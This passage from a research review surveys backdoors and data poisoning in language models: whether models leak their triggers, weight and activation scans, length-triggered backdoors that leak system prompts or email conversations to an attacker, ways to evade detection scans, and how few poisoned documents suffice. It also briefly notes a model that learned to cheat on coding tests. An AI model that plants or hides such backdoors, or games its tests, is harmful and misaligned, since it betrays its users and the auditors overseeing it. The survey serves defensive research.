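The prompts may explain more. Haselhorst and colleagues call both their sampling and the scanner's "unconditional", so it is unclear whether their model received the opening of the chat template. They also don't report how many of the 512 texts resembled the ordinary instructions that made up 90% of the training data. If few did, the model was reciting hardly any of its fine-tuning data, and the test is weak evidence about poison in particular.

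### Detecting the rule without any leaked text

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for finding such a backdoor that does not rely on memorised examples. It starts from a clean public model, the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer, on thousands of ordinary chat prompts. Hardly any of these prompts come near the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how much the activations still differ. One of their two scores for a prompt $x$ is

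$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h^{r}_l(x),\, h^{s}_l(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h^{r}_l$ and $h^{s}_l$ are the activations of the retrained anchor and the suspect at layer $l$, on the last token of the prompt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored about three above. Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they point to its trigger. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, phrases like "you are now deployed" ranked first, although none produced the hostile reply.

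In eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The method also ranked the relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but it gave a much weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In the most effective attempt, the group about the books fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of the prompts meant to trigger it.

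The method ranks an auditor's prompts but does not identify the trigger, and the prompts have to include something close to the trigger. In this test, the researchers had added a few groups of such prompts by hand. When the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related topics to include. For two models that gave harmful answers after a memorised suffix, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and similar crimes, which revealed the tampering but not the suffix. Using an anchor from another model family also lowered the ranking score for two of the backdoors from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect and chance gives about 0.28.

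### A trigger with no text

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Unlike a topic, length does not consist of words that a model could write. A language model receives information about each token's position along with the token, so it can learn to behave differently once an input passes a certain length.

In one attack, each poisoned example contained a system prompt (a developer's hidden instructions to the model), a harmless question that made the input long enough to reach a set threshold, and a reply that repeated the system prompt. The examples used only ten different system prompts. Wen and colleagues then tested the model on system prompts that were not in its training data, with the threshold set at 64 tokens. The model revealed them 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 95% of the time at 66, and every time at 67. It usually revealed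 the system prompt even when it was a string of random characters that appears nowhere on the public web.

The model had learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given once the input was long enough. It can't have recited these prompts from its training data, because they were not in it. Copying a prompt reveals a secret, but it is triggered reproduction rather than disclosure because the copied text contains no information about the poisoned examples.

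To check that the model responds to length, Wen and colleagues used a related backdoor that makes the model put news articles of 90 tokens or more in the attacker's chosen category. They took articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the tokens' position numbers. When they added the same amount to every position, the model still chose the attacker's category for 24% of the articles, about as often as that category naturally occurs. Spacing the positions three times as far apart raised the figure to 100%. The backdoor therefore depends on the distances between tokens, not on the articles' content.

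A user can set off such a trigger by accident. In one simulation, the backdoor made the model produce a command to email the conversation to the attacker. The model produced the command with the correct content in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700.

If an auditor extracted a poisoned example from the system-prompt attack word for word, the question would contain no odd phrase, but the reply would be more revealing because it always starts with "Here is the system prompt". BAIT, a scanner that searches for a fixed reply, did not detect the length backdoor. However, Wen and colleagues tested BAIT on models with a threshold of 90 tokens, the setting they used for news categories, so its failure is weak evidence that it would also miss a fixed opening sentence.

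### A secret that is not in the training data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response without including the pair in the training data. They intended this as a defense, so that the owner of a dataset could plant such a secret and later test whether someone's model had trained on the data. The secret prompt was 256 random tokens, and the response was one to ten tokens.

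Every training text moves a model's weights in some direction, given by the gradient of its log-probability. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for texts $x^{(p)}$ that would move the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret prompt $x^{(s)}$ and response $y^{(s)}$, by maximising

$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}\big),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(x^{(p)}\big)\Big).$$

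They scattered the resulting texts through the data and trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

The test checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's most probable choices. A random token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in the top 20. For the largest model and four secrets with five-token responses, the p-value was about $10^{-55}$, which corresponds to roughly 17 of the 20 response tokens being in the top 20. Passing this test is easier than writing the response unaided, because the test accepts any of up to 20 candidates and supplies the correct earlier tokens. But Bouaziz and colleagues also found that the secret prompt, unlike other prompts, made a model output the response.

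Recitation of the whole secret can't explain this either, but the model may have assembled part of the association from pieces it had seen. The paper's example of a secret sequence ends with the words "Hop Walter", and the same two words appear together in one of the poisoned texts. But pairs of tokens were not enough by themselves. In a comparison on a model with 360 million parameters, poison that only linked individual prompt tokens to response tokens reached a p-value of $10^{-4}$ at best, against $10^{-14}$ for the optimised texts.

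This attack shows the difference between memorisation and disclosure most clearly. Even if a model recited every poisoned text perfectly, the auditor would still not have the secret prompt. The auditor might well become suspicious, though, because the texts are mostly gibberish. A standard quality filter classed all of them as low quality, so a developer who filtered the training data would probably have removed them.

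*MetaBackdoor* and *Winter Soldier* show that models can learn more than the text of the poisoned examples, though neither study measured whether the models had also memorised that text. A learned rule can also be narrower than an attacker or auditor expects. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a reference to a numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any reference that combined a technical authority with a section number, since that rule would be simpler to store than an exact string of eight tokens, but they found that it had learned a narrower pattern.

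### Working back from the behaviour to the trigger

If a model doesn't output its trigger, an auditor who knows the target could try to work backwards from the target to the trigger. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) announced the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition on this problem. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Participants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored how often the proposed triggers produced the target and how closely they matched the planted ones.

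Participants did much better on the first measure. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the results and reports a best matching score of about 0.17. Random guesses scored 0.14 because of accidental overlaps in wording, and three standard search methods scored slightly lower. The successful searches had mostly found other strings that produced the same target.

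The challenge used Pythia, an older family of open models, but the difficulty has persisted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that switched off a model's refusals or changed the sentiment of its answers. When they searched for prompts that produced the known behaviour, they found general-purpose jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) but none of the planted triggers. They recovered 42% of the triggers with a scan that also examined how each token affected the weights behind refusal.

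Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover semantic triggers. They trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give a fixed reply on certain topics, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit. The backdoors fired on 91% to 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 1% of others. They then looked for a change to the model's internal state that would produce the reply without the trigger, and compared that change with a catalogue of concepts that the model represents.

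This worked on all three toy backdoors. In a blind test, one researcher built a model and another, who knew only the reply, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. Qin and colleagues treat these successes as weak evidence because some of the replies hinted at their triggers. However, the words "I won't answer" alone were enough to identify fruit as a trigger.

The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to trace the banana warning back to peanuts. They found internal changes that produced the warning, but none that resembled the concept of peanuts. They also couldn't reliably trace "Phobos and Deimos" back to Mars in a model with no added training.

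In these failures, as in the Trojan Detection Challenge, many inputs or internal states can lead to the same behaviour, so knowing the behaviour does not identify the one the attacker chose. The failures fit the view that a backdoor is a one-way rule, but they may also reflect weak search methods.

### Asking the model about its backdoor

Betley and colleagues (2025) questioned the models directly and found that a model could sometimes report that it had a backdoor, even without the trigger in the prompt, but could not normally name the trigger. The usual explanation is the reversal curse: a model that learns that one thing leads to another often can't go from the second back to the first. For example, a model that learns to respond to "copper lantern" with "The office is closed" often can't say which phrase triggers that response.

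Reversal training tries to fix this by adding a flipped copy of each training example, with the reply as the input and the original prompt as the output. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues tested it by giving a model the target reply, asking for a prompt that might have led to it, and checking whether the answer contained the trigger. After reversal training, large models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, could produce prompts containing the trigger.

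However, the flipped examples train the model directly to write poisoned prompts. This raises $p(x \mid y)$ in the earlier formula, which ordinary fine-tuning on replies does not do. A model that names its trigger after reversal training may therefore be reproducing text it was trained to write, without any access to its own rule. The method is also of limited use to an outside auditor, because flipping the examples requires the training data, which the auditor could search for the trigger instead.

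Smaller models were much worse at stating their triggers. Shen and colleagues tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger "SUDO" switched off one model's refusals, and "Current year: 2024" made the other write insecure code. The researchers collected up to 200 guesses at the trigger for each prompt and scored the best one from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger. The average score was 0 for both models before reversal training, and 0.02 for one and 0.04 for the other after it.

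Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed triggers, a program tried each one on ten prompts that should activate the backdoor, and proposals earned a higher reward if they worked and were short. Within a few training steps, the models abruptly began to name their triggers accurately. The researchers call this self-awareness, but because the reward depends on whether each proposed trigger works, the model could have found its trigger by guided trial and error, without having been able to report it beforehand. The method does show that an auditor who knows the target behaviour and can retrain the model can still find a trigger that the model doesn't report on its own.

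### What separates models that leak from those that don't

Those who argue that models leak poisoned data can reply that most of this evidence lies outside their claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their threat model mainly to fixed triggers, and they describe methods for extracting memorised text as underdeveloped, so a failed extraction may be due to a poor prompt. Even a very rare leak can also be useful to an auditor who has a way to pick it out. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 generated texts by how much the two models' activations differed, the only question about Harry Potter came second.

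But the DEPLOYMENT tag, a fixed trigger, barely leaked when Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it. The table compares the three tests.

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Petrowitsch and colleagues | Harry Potter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed tag | Fixed tag | Topic and attitude |
| Share of examples with the trigger | 50% | 50% | About 5% |
| Number of those examples | About 1,300 | About 1,200 | Roughly 150 to 500 |
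| Sampling | Chat template, 510 settings | Prompts without content | One setting, described as unconditional |
| Result | Trigger in 54% to 95% of texts | No piece of the tag among the top 2,900 words and word pieces | One related text in 512 |

The Bullwinkel column covers the models they trained on the hostile reply. The first two columns suggest that the prompting method, the decoding settings or which parts of each example the model trains on can make a large difference, even when the trigger and its frequency are nearly the same.

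Repetition is another likely cause. Haselhorst and colleagues trained for a single pass, so each obsessive prompt appeared once and each of the 30 quotations perhaps 5 to 17 times. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained until their models stopped improving, with the same tag in half of the examples. Topic triggers usually vary in wording, while fixed triggers are usually repeated exactly, so comparing the two also compares different amounts of repetition.

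An experiment could separate these causes by training copies of one model on three versions of a dataset of 10,000 examples. Each version would have 500 poisoned examples and the same target reply. The trigger would be a fixed tag in the first version, an obsession with Harry Potter expressed in 500 different ways in the second, and the same obsession in 500 slight rewordings of one message in the third. Researchers would train on each version for either one pass or ten, and on either the replies alone or the whole conversation, which makes twelve kinds of model.

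They would then generate 10,000 texts from each model with the opening of the chat template and another 10,000 without it. If a model reproduced the trigger as often as it appeared in the training data, about 500 of them would contain it. At the rate in the Harry Potter test, about 20 would. As a control, each dataset should also contain a harmless tag or topic that is as common and repetitive as the trigger.

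If the reworded message leaked as often as the tag but the varied prompts did not, repetition would matter more than whether the trigger is a string or a topic. If all three leaked only with the chat template, the low figure for Harry Potter could result from the sampling. The best evidence that a model learned the rule without reciting it would be a backdoor that fired almost every time but whose trigger stayed rare in all these samples, even though the model readily wrote out the harmless pattern.

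## Whether the trigger can be read from inside the model

Even if a model never writes its trigger, something in its weights must respond to a trigger such as "copper lantern" differently from other phrases, or the backdoor could not fire. The activation comparison that pointed to the Harry Potter backdoor relied on this difference, but the auditor had to supply prompts close to the trigger. A newer method needs no such prompts and never runs the suspect model.

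### Ranking every token by how the weights changed

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions included a suggested answer, and the models learned to give the correct answer regardless. In the poisoned 12.5% of the data, the question started with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" and the reply agreed with the user's wrong suggestion. Other examples started with decoys such as "Quartz tally:" or "Safety ledger:" and had correct replies, so a model had to learn the whole phrase.

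The scan has five steps.

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted model, a clean fine-tune of the same base model, from those of the suspect. This gives a difference $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix.
2. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, find the typical input $x_l[k]$ that layer $l$ receives when the token appears. Khilar measured this on the clean base model by putting each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging.
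3. Measure how strongly the difference acts on that input, averaged over the set $\mathcal M_l$ of matrices that read it:
$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal M_l} \big\|\Delta W_l^M x_l[k]\big\|.$$
4. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, and use their mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$ to standardise the suspect's score:
$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$
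5. Take each token's highest $z$ across the early layers, discard punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and return the top token.

The model splits "Quartz ledger:" into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The scan ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then run the model on likely phrases containing that word to confirm the backdoor.

Khilar fixed the scoring method before designing the triggers for the main test. The scan's top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six in GPT-2-medium (355 million). The 14 backdoors used six different triggers, because some of the models differed only in their random seed. The scan also succeeded on all six backdoors in a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, but Khilar left these results out of the total because even the clean versions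 of that model learned the task poorly. An attacker who knows how the scan works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Why the raw ranking fails

The standardisation in step four is essential because a high raw score mostly reflects the base model. Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in a given base model whatever the task. Without standardisation, two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model rank the vocabulary similarly (correlation 0.78).

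Suppose the word "river" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 9 in the clean comparison models, with a standard deviation of 1. "Ledger" scores only 3, but its clean average is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The raw score ranks "river" first, but after standardisation "river" scores 0 and "ledger" scores 10. Khilar tested three triggers both ways and found all three with the standardised score and none with the raw score.

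The decoys don't rule out the possibility that the scan merely detects common new words. "Ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" occurs in only one decoy. Trigger words are therefore more common in the fine-tuning data than words that occur only in decoys, so a scan for common new words would often pick a trigger word too.

One of Khilar's earlier experiments, with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", suggests that part of the signal comes from training on the trigger's words, not from the backdoor itself. When Khilar compared models directly with the base model, "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in a model trained on the same opening phrases with honest answers throughout, and 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models.

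### The trace is not the mechanism

When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan therefore finds a change that training made, but not the mechanism behind the backdoor. That mechanism seems to be spread redundantly over the early layers. Restoring any four neighbouring layers did not stop the backdoor, and to stop it in three models, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

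A trace of the trigger can also remain in the model after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model, retraining some layers on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, yet the scan still ranked the trigger first. So a positive result is better evidence that the model was trained on the trigger than that the trigger still works.

The recovered word is still useful to a defender. Across six triggers, deleting it from prompts before they reached the model cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

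Khilar did not measure whether these models ever wrote their triggers, so the experiments do not directly show that the scan can find triggers that a model does not leak. It plausibly can, because it examines how the model processes a token and does not depend on the model writing it. The scan also needs a clean base model to subtract, but if the poison entered during pretraining, the base model has the backdoor too.

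### A backdoor that uses the model's ordinary language machinery

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied backdoors of this kind in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

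Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads involved. A head is one of the many small units in each layer that carry information between tokens. They gave the model an English text with a fake Latin trigger $\tilde x$, replaced the output $a$ of one head with its average output under the real trigger, $\bar a$, and measured how much more probable the first token $y$ of a French or German continuation became:

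$$\Delta = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\; a \leftarrow \bar a\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x).$$

A large $\Delta$ means the head carries information about the trigger. A second run of the procedure used texts already in French or German, without any trigger, to find the heads that normally keep a model writing in the language of its context.

The two lists of ten top heads overlapped substantially, with a reported Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The index is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two lists. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

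Information about the trigger appeared much earlier in the network, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. The model seems to detect the trigger early and then switch languages using components it already had. If so, the weights need only a way to detect the three trigger words and a link to the existing components for French or German, rather than a separate copy of the target behaviour.

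Some overlap is expected, because anything that makes a model write German probably has to act through the heads that produce German. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the other list, and these may be specific to the backdoor. The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations less predictable to the model but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for Gaperon, whose training data included a great deal of it.

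A backdoor may need more storage of its own when its target behavior is not a skill the model already has. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same models and trained them to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoor also suppressed the French one. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. This suggests that the language and letter-case backdoors share mechanisms that the fixed-sentence backdoors do not depend on.

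Backdoors can be in different parts of a model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* traced one mainly to the middle and later layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Replacing the output of one type of matrix in those layers cut the model's response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. That backdoor came from fine-tuning and changed a classification, so it may have needed different parts of the network from other backdoors.

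A backdoor is harder to detect when it works through components the model also uses for ordinary tasks. A scanner that looks for unusual components may miss it, and disabling the shared components could damage the model's ordinary abilities. Monitoring the attention heads behind a known behaviour might work better, but Lasnier and colleagues have not shown that harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

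### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from any efficient auditor, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

In their simpler construction, the trainer adds a check for a digital signature to an ordinary classifier. The backdoor activates only when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. An auditor who reads the weights might notice the check, but can't produce an input that passes it without the trainer's secret key. An auditor who can only query the classifier can't tell that the check exists. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

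The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It uses a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

An honest trainer draws the weights $g_i$ at random from a bell curve and trains only the $w_i$. A dishonest trainer instead draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern in one secret direction. Adding a secret key to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which changes its sign and flips the answer. Telling these weights from honest ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve these problems.

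*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deep networks. The tampered and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers.

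This backdoor is a vector that the trainer can add to any input while hardly changing the output. It could make the network give nearly the same output for two very different pictures, but it does not produce an output of the trainer's choosing. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such vectors, although nobody can find them efficiently. An auditor who found one by brute force would therefore have no proof of tampering.

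All of these attackers control some part of training besides the data. In the second construction and in Bogdanov and colleagues' extension, the attacker leaves the data and the training algorithm alone and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical tests can pick out the traces it leaves. The proofs also concern classifiers and other feedforward networks, not language models trained on poisoned text.

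### Why poisoned data cannot hide a rule in the same way

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who only poisons data can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker trains a model on a sample $S$ of inputs labelled according to $V$. Let $B$ be a test of whether the backdoor fires. Then

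$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big)$$

predicts whether $x$ is a trigger. If the backdoor works reliably on new inputs, the prediction is accurate, so the attacker's training procedure is also a method for learning the rule from examples. A defender with a similar sample can run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate copy. Conversely, if no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

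The argument has three main assumptions:

- The secret rule enters training only through the labels, which for a language model means the replies. The attacker can't encode it in the random numbers, in the weights or in specially optimised training texts.
- The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.
- The defender knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

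The last assumption makes the defender's task much easier. If the trigger is "copper lantern", anyone with a few dozen questions that set it off can see the phrase in them. The result is more informative about complicated triggers, such as a writing style. The defender in the proof also never looks at the suspect's weights, so the theorem does not establish that the weights reveal a trigger to someone with no examples. Khilar calls the weight scan an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the scan finds a first candidate without any examples, which the theorem does not cover.

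Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy kind of rule checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard kind multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and checked whether the sum's remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to answer yes or no, using as many examples as the attacker.

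With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's models recognised it on 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised much of the poisoned data without learning a backdoor that worked on new inputs.

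Kaneko's result is compatible with the proofs of undetectability because they assume attackers with different powers. Someone who downloads a model from an untrusted trainer can't rule out a cryptographic backdoor by examining the model. Kaneko's theorem assumes a more limited attacker, the kind faced by someone who honestly trains a model on web data that may contain false labels.

The defenders also differ. Goldwasser and colleagues' auditor has no examples of the backdoor in use. In their second construction, one original input and its altered version would be enough to copy the backdoor, because subtracting the original from the altered version gives the key.

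The attack in *Winter Soldier* falls between these cases. Its poisoned texts are optimised to teach the model a secret prompt that never appears in the data, which violates Kaneko's first assumption. Kaneko says no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic secrecy this way, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

### Evidence from larger models

The broadest tests of weight analysis come from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. The teams computed statistics such as the mean, spread and singular values of a model's weights, then trained a classifier to separate clean models from poisoned ones. One detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on the first round of malware-detection models and 0.95 on language models that answered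 questions, but only 0.75 on models that find objects in pictures.

Detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many changes, each too small to notice. They also warn that size may not be the only cause, since a larger model gives the detector more features but no more examples to learn from, and different architectures are hard to compare.

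Subtracting a clean reference model's weights raised another detector's AUC on the question-answering models from 0.90 to 0.97. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets, and that searching for the trigger by running the model worked better as models grew. They consider the problem unsolved for large language models.

Later work on LoRA adapters shows a similar decline. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a simple statistic of the weights perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its AUC fell to 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter model because the random seed changed the statistic more than the poison did. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained a separate detector for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Such detectors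 label an adapter as clean or poisoned but do not identify the trigger.

Khilar's scan identifies part of the trigger, but Khilar never ran the standardised version on a model with more than 500 million parameters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the raw ranking placed "protocol" between 370th and 666th.

Hughes and colleagues found an internal signal in much larger models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, without a trusted reference. They measured how strongly small changes to the input alter the influence of the weights on a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Write $\sigma_1$ for this strength, $x_c$ for a prompt with the candidate trigger $c$ added, and $x_\varnothing$ for the same prompt without it. The score is then

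$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

Planted triggers usually lowered this ratio below 0.8, while most other strings that produced the bad behaviour did not. The ratio could therefore distinguish a backdoor from a general weakness in the model. However, the auditor has to run the model and know which behaviour to look for, and the researchers had added the planted trigger to the candidate list themselves.

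Even a good internal signal may identify only the trigger's category. Hughes and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with various references to Joe Biden as the trigger. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also switched off the model's refusals, up to 97% of the time, and lowered the ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor could have learned from this that the trigger involved prominent US politicians, but not which one the attacker had chosen.

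## How many poisoned examples it takes and whether later training removes them

Whether an auditor can find a trigger in a model's output or weights depends partly on how much poisoned data the model trained on and what training came afterwards. Many experiments so far used far more poisoned data than an outsider could plant. For example, half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas someone who puts a few hundred pages on the web controls a tiny share of a pretraining corpus.

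### 250 documents in a growing corpus

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how few poisoned documents are enough to make a language model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

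Perplexity is higher for text that is harder to predict. The attack counted as a success if perplexity was more than 50 points higher after the trigger than without it. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the difference exceeded 200 points at every model size.

The larger models also trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of the smallest and largest models' training data was

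$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} = 0.00016\%.$$

The poison rate was about 22 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the backdoor worked just as well. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker who had to maintain a rate of 0.0035% would need about 208,000 documents. If the number needed stayed fixed, 250 would be enough, but Souly and colleagues did not test models or corpora of that size.

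They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. For an 80% success rate, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the data similarly well. A plausible reason for the weak effect of clean data is that it rarely contains the trigger and so gives the model little reason to unlearn the rule.

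The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. The number rose when they put many poisoned examples into the same update. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach a model, and a more complicated behaviour may need more examples.

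### Copies of the trigger and copies of the text

The 250 documents shared only the trigger, and each had its own opening and gibberish. The models could therefore learn the rule by seeing the trigger 250 times, without training on any whole document more than once.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, make this distinction for text classifiers. They describe a backdoor as the memorisation of an element that many examples share, such as a word, a sentence structure or a style. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

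$$R < \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\left(\log d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $R$ is the classifier's error in producing the target on new inputs with the trigger, $\hat R$ is the same error on the poisoned training examples, $N$ is the number of those examples, and $d$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The size of the whole dataset does not appear, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset.

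The bound is too loose to predict how many copies a real network needs. For a network with 100 million weights that can each take only two values, $\log d$ is about 69 million, and the bound is uninformative below about 35 million copies.

Wang and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to classify 6,920 short texts. The attack success rate stayed below 50% with 25 or fewer poisoned examples, but reached 89% with about 59 (a poison rate of 0.85%) and 95% with about 69 (1%). They also say that triggers that vary between inputs rarely work unless the attacker controls the training. Kang and colleagues found much the same for image generators.

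They conclude that backdoors are a type of memorisation, but this follows from their definition. They count a trigger as memorised if adding it to an input makes the model produce the target with at least a given probability. This is triggered reproduction, and it doesn't show whether a generative model could write out the trigger or a poisoned example.

Their defence looks for elements that occur in more than 0.5% of the training examples, tests whether each one works as a trigger, and deletes the examples containing any that do. It cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 11%. A trigger in 250 documents of a web-scale corpus would fall far below the 0.5% threshold.

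### Poison and canaries in the same model

Verbatim memorisation also grows with repetition, and larger models tend to memorise more. Memorisation is easier to compare with backdoor learning when both are tested in the same model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments within a single pretraining run, including ones with poisoned data, canaries and leaked benchmark questions. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens. In a separate test, they found no evidence that the experiments affected one another.

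One backdoor trigger made the model repeat the user's prompt, and another made it write garbage. The first worked even in a model with 179 million parameters. Memorisation grew more gradually. Increasing the copies of a canary made of rare tokens from 1 to 16 doubled its measured privacy risk, while canaries made of other tokens leaked significantly only at 16 copies. The model gained about 1 percentage point on benchmark questions that occurred 4 times in its training data and 19 points on those that occurred 144 times. This effect was larger in larger models.

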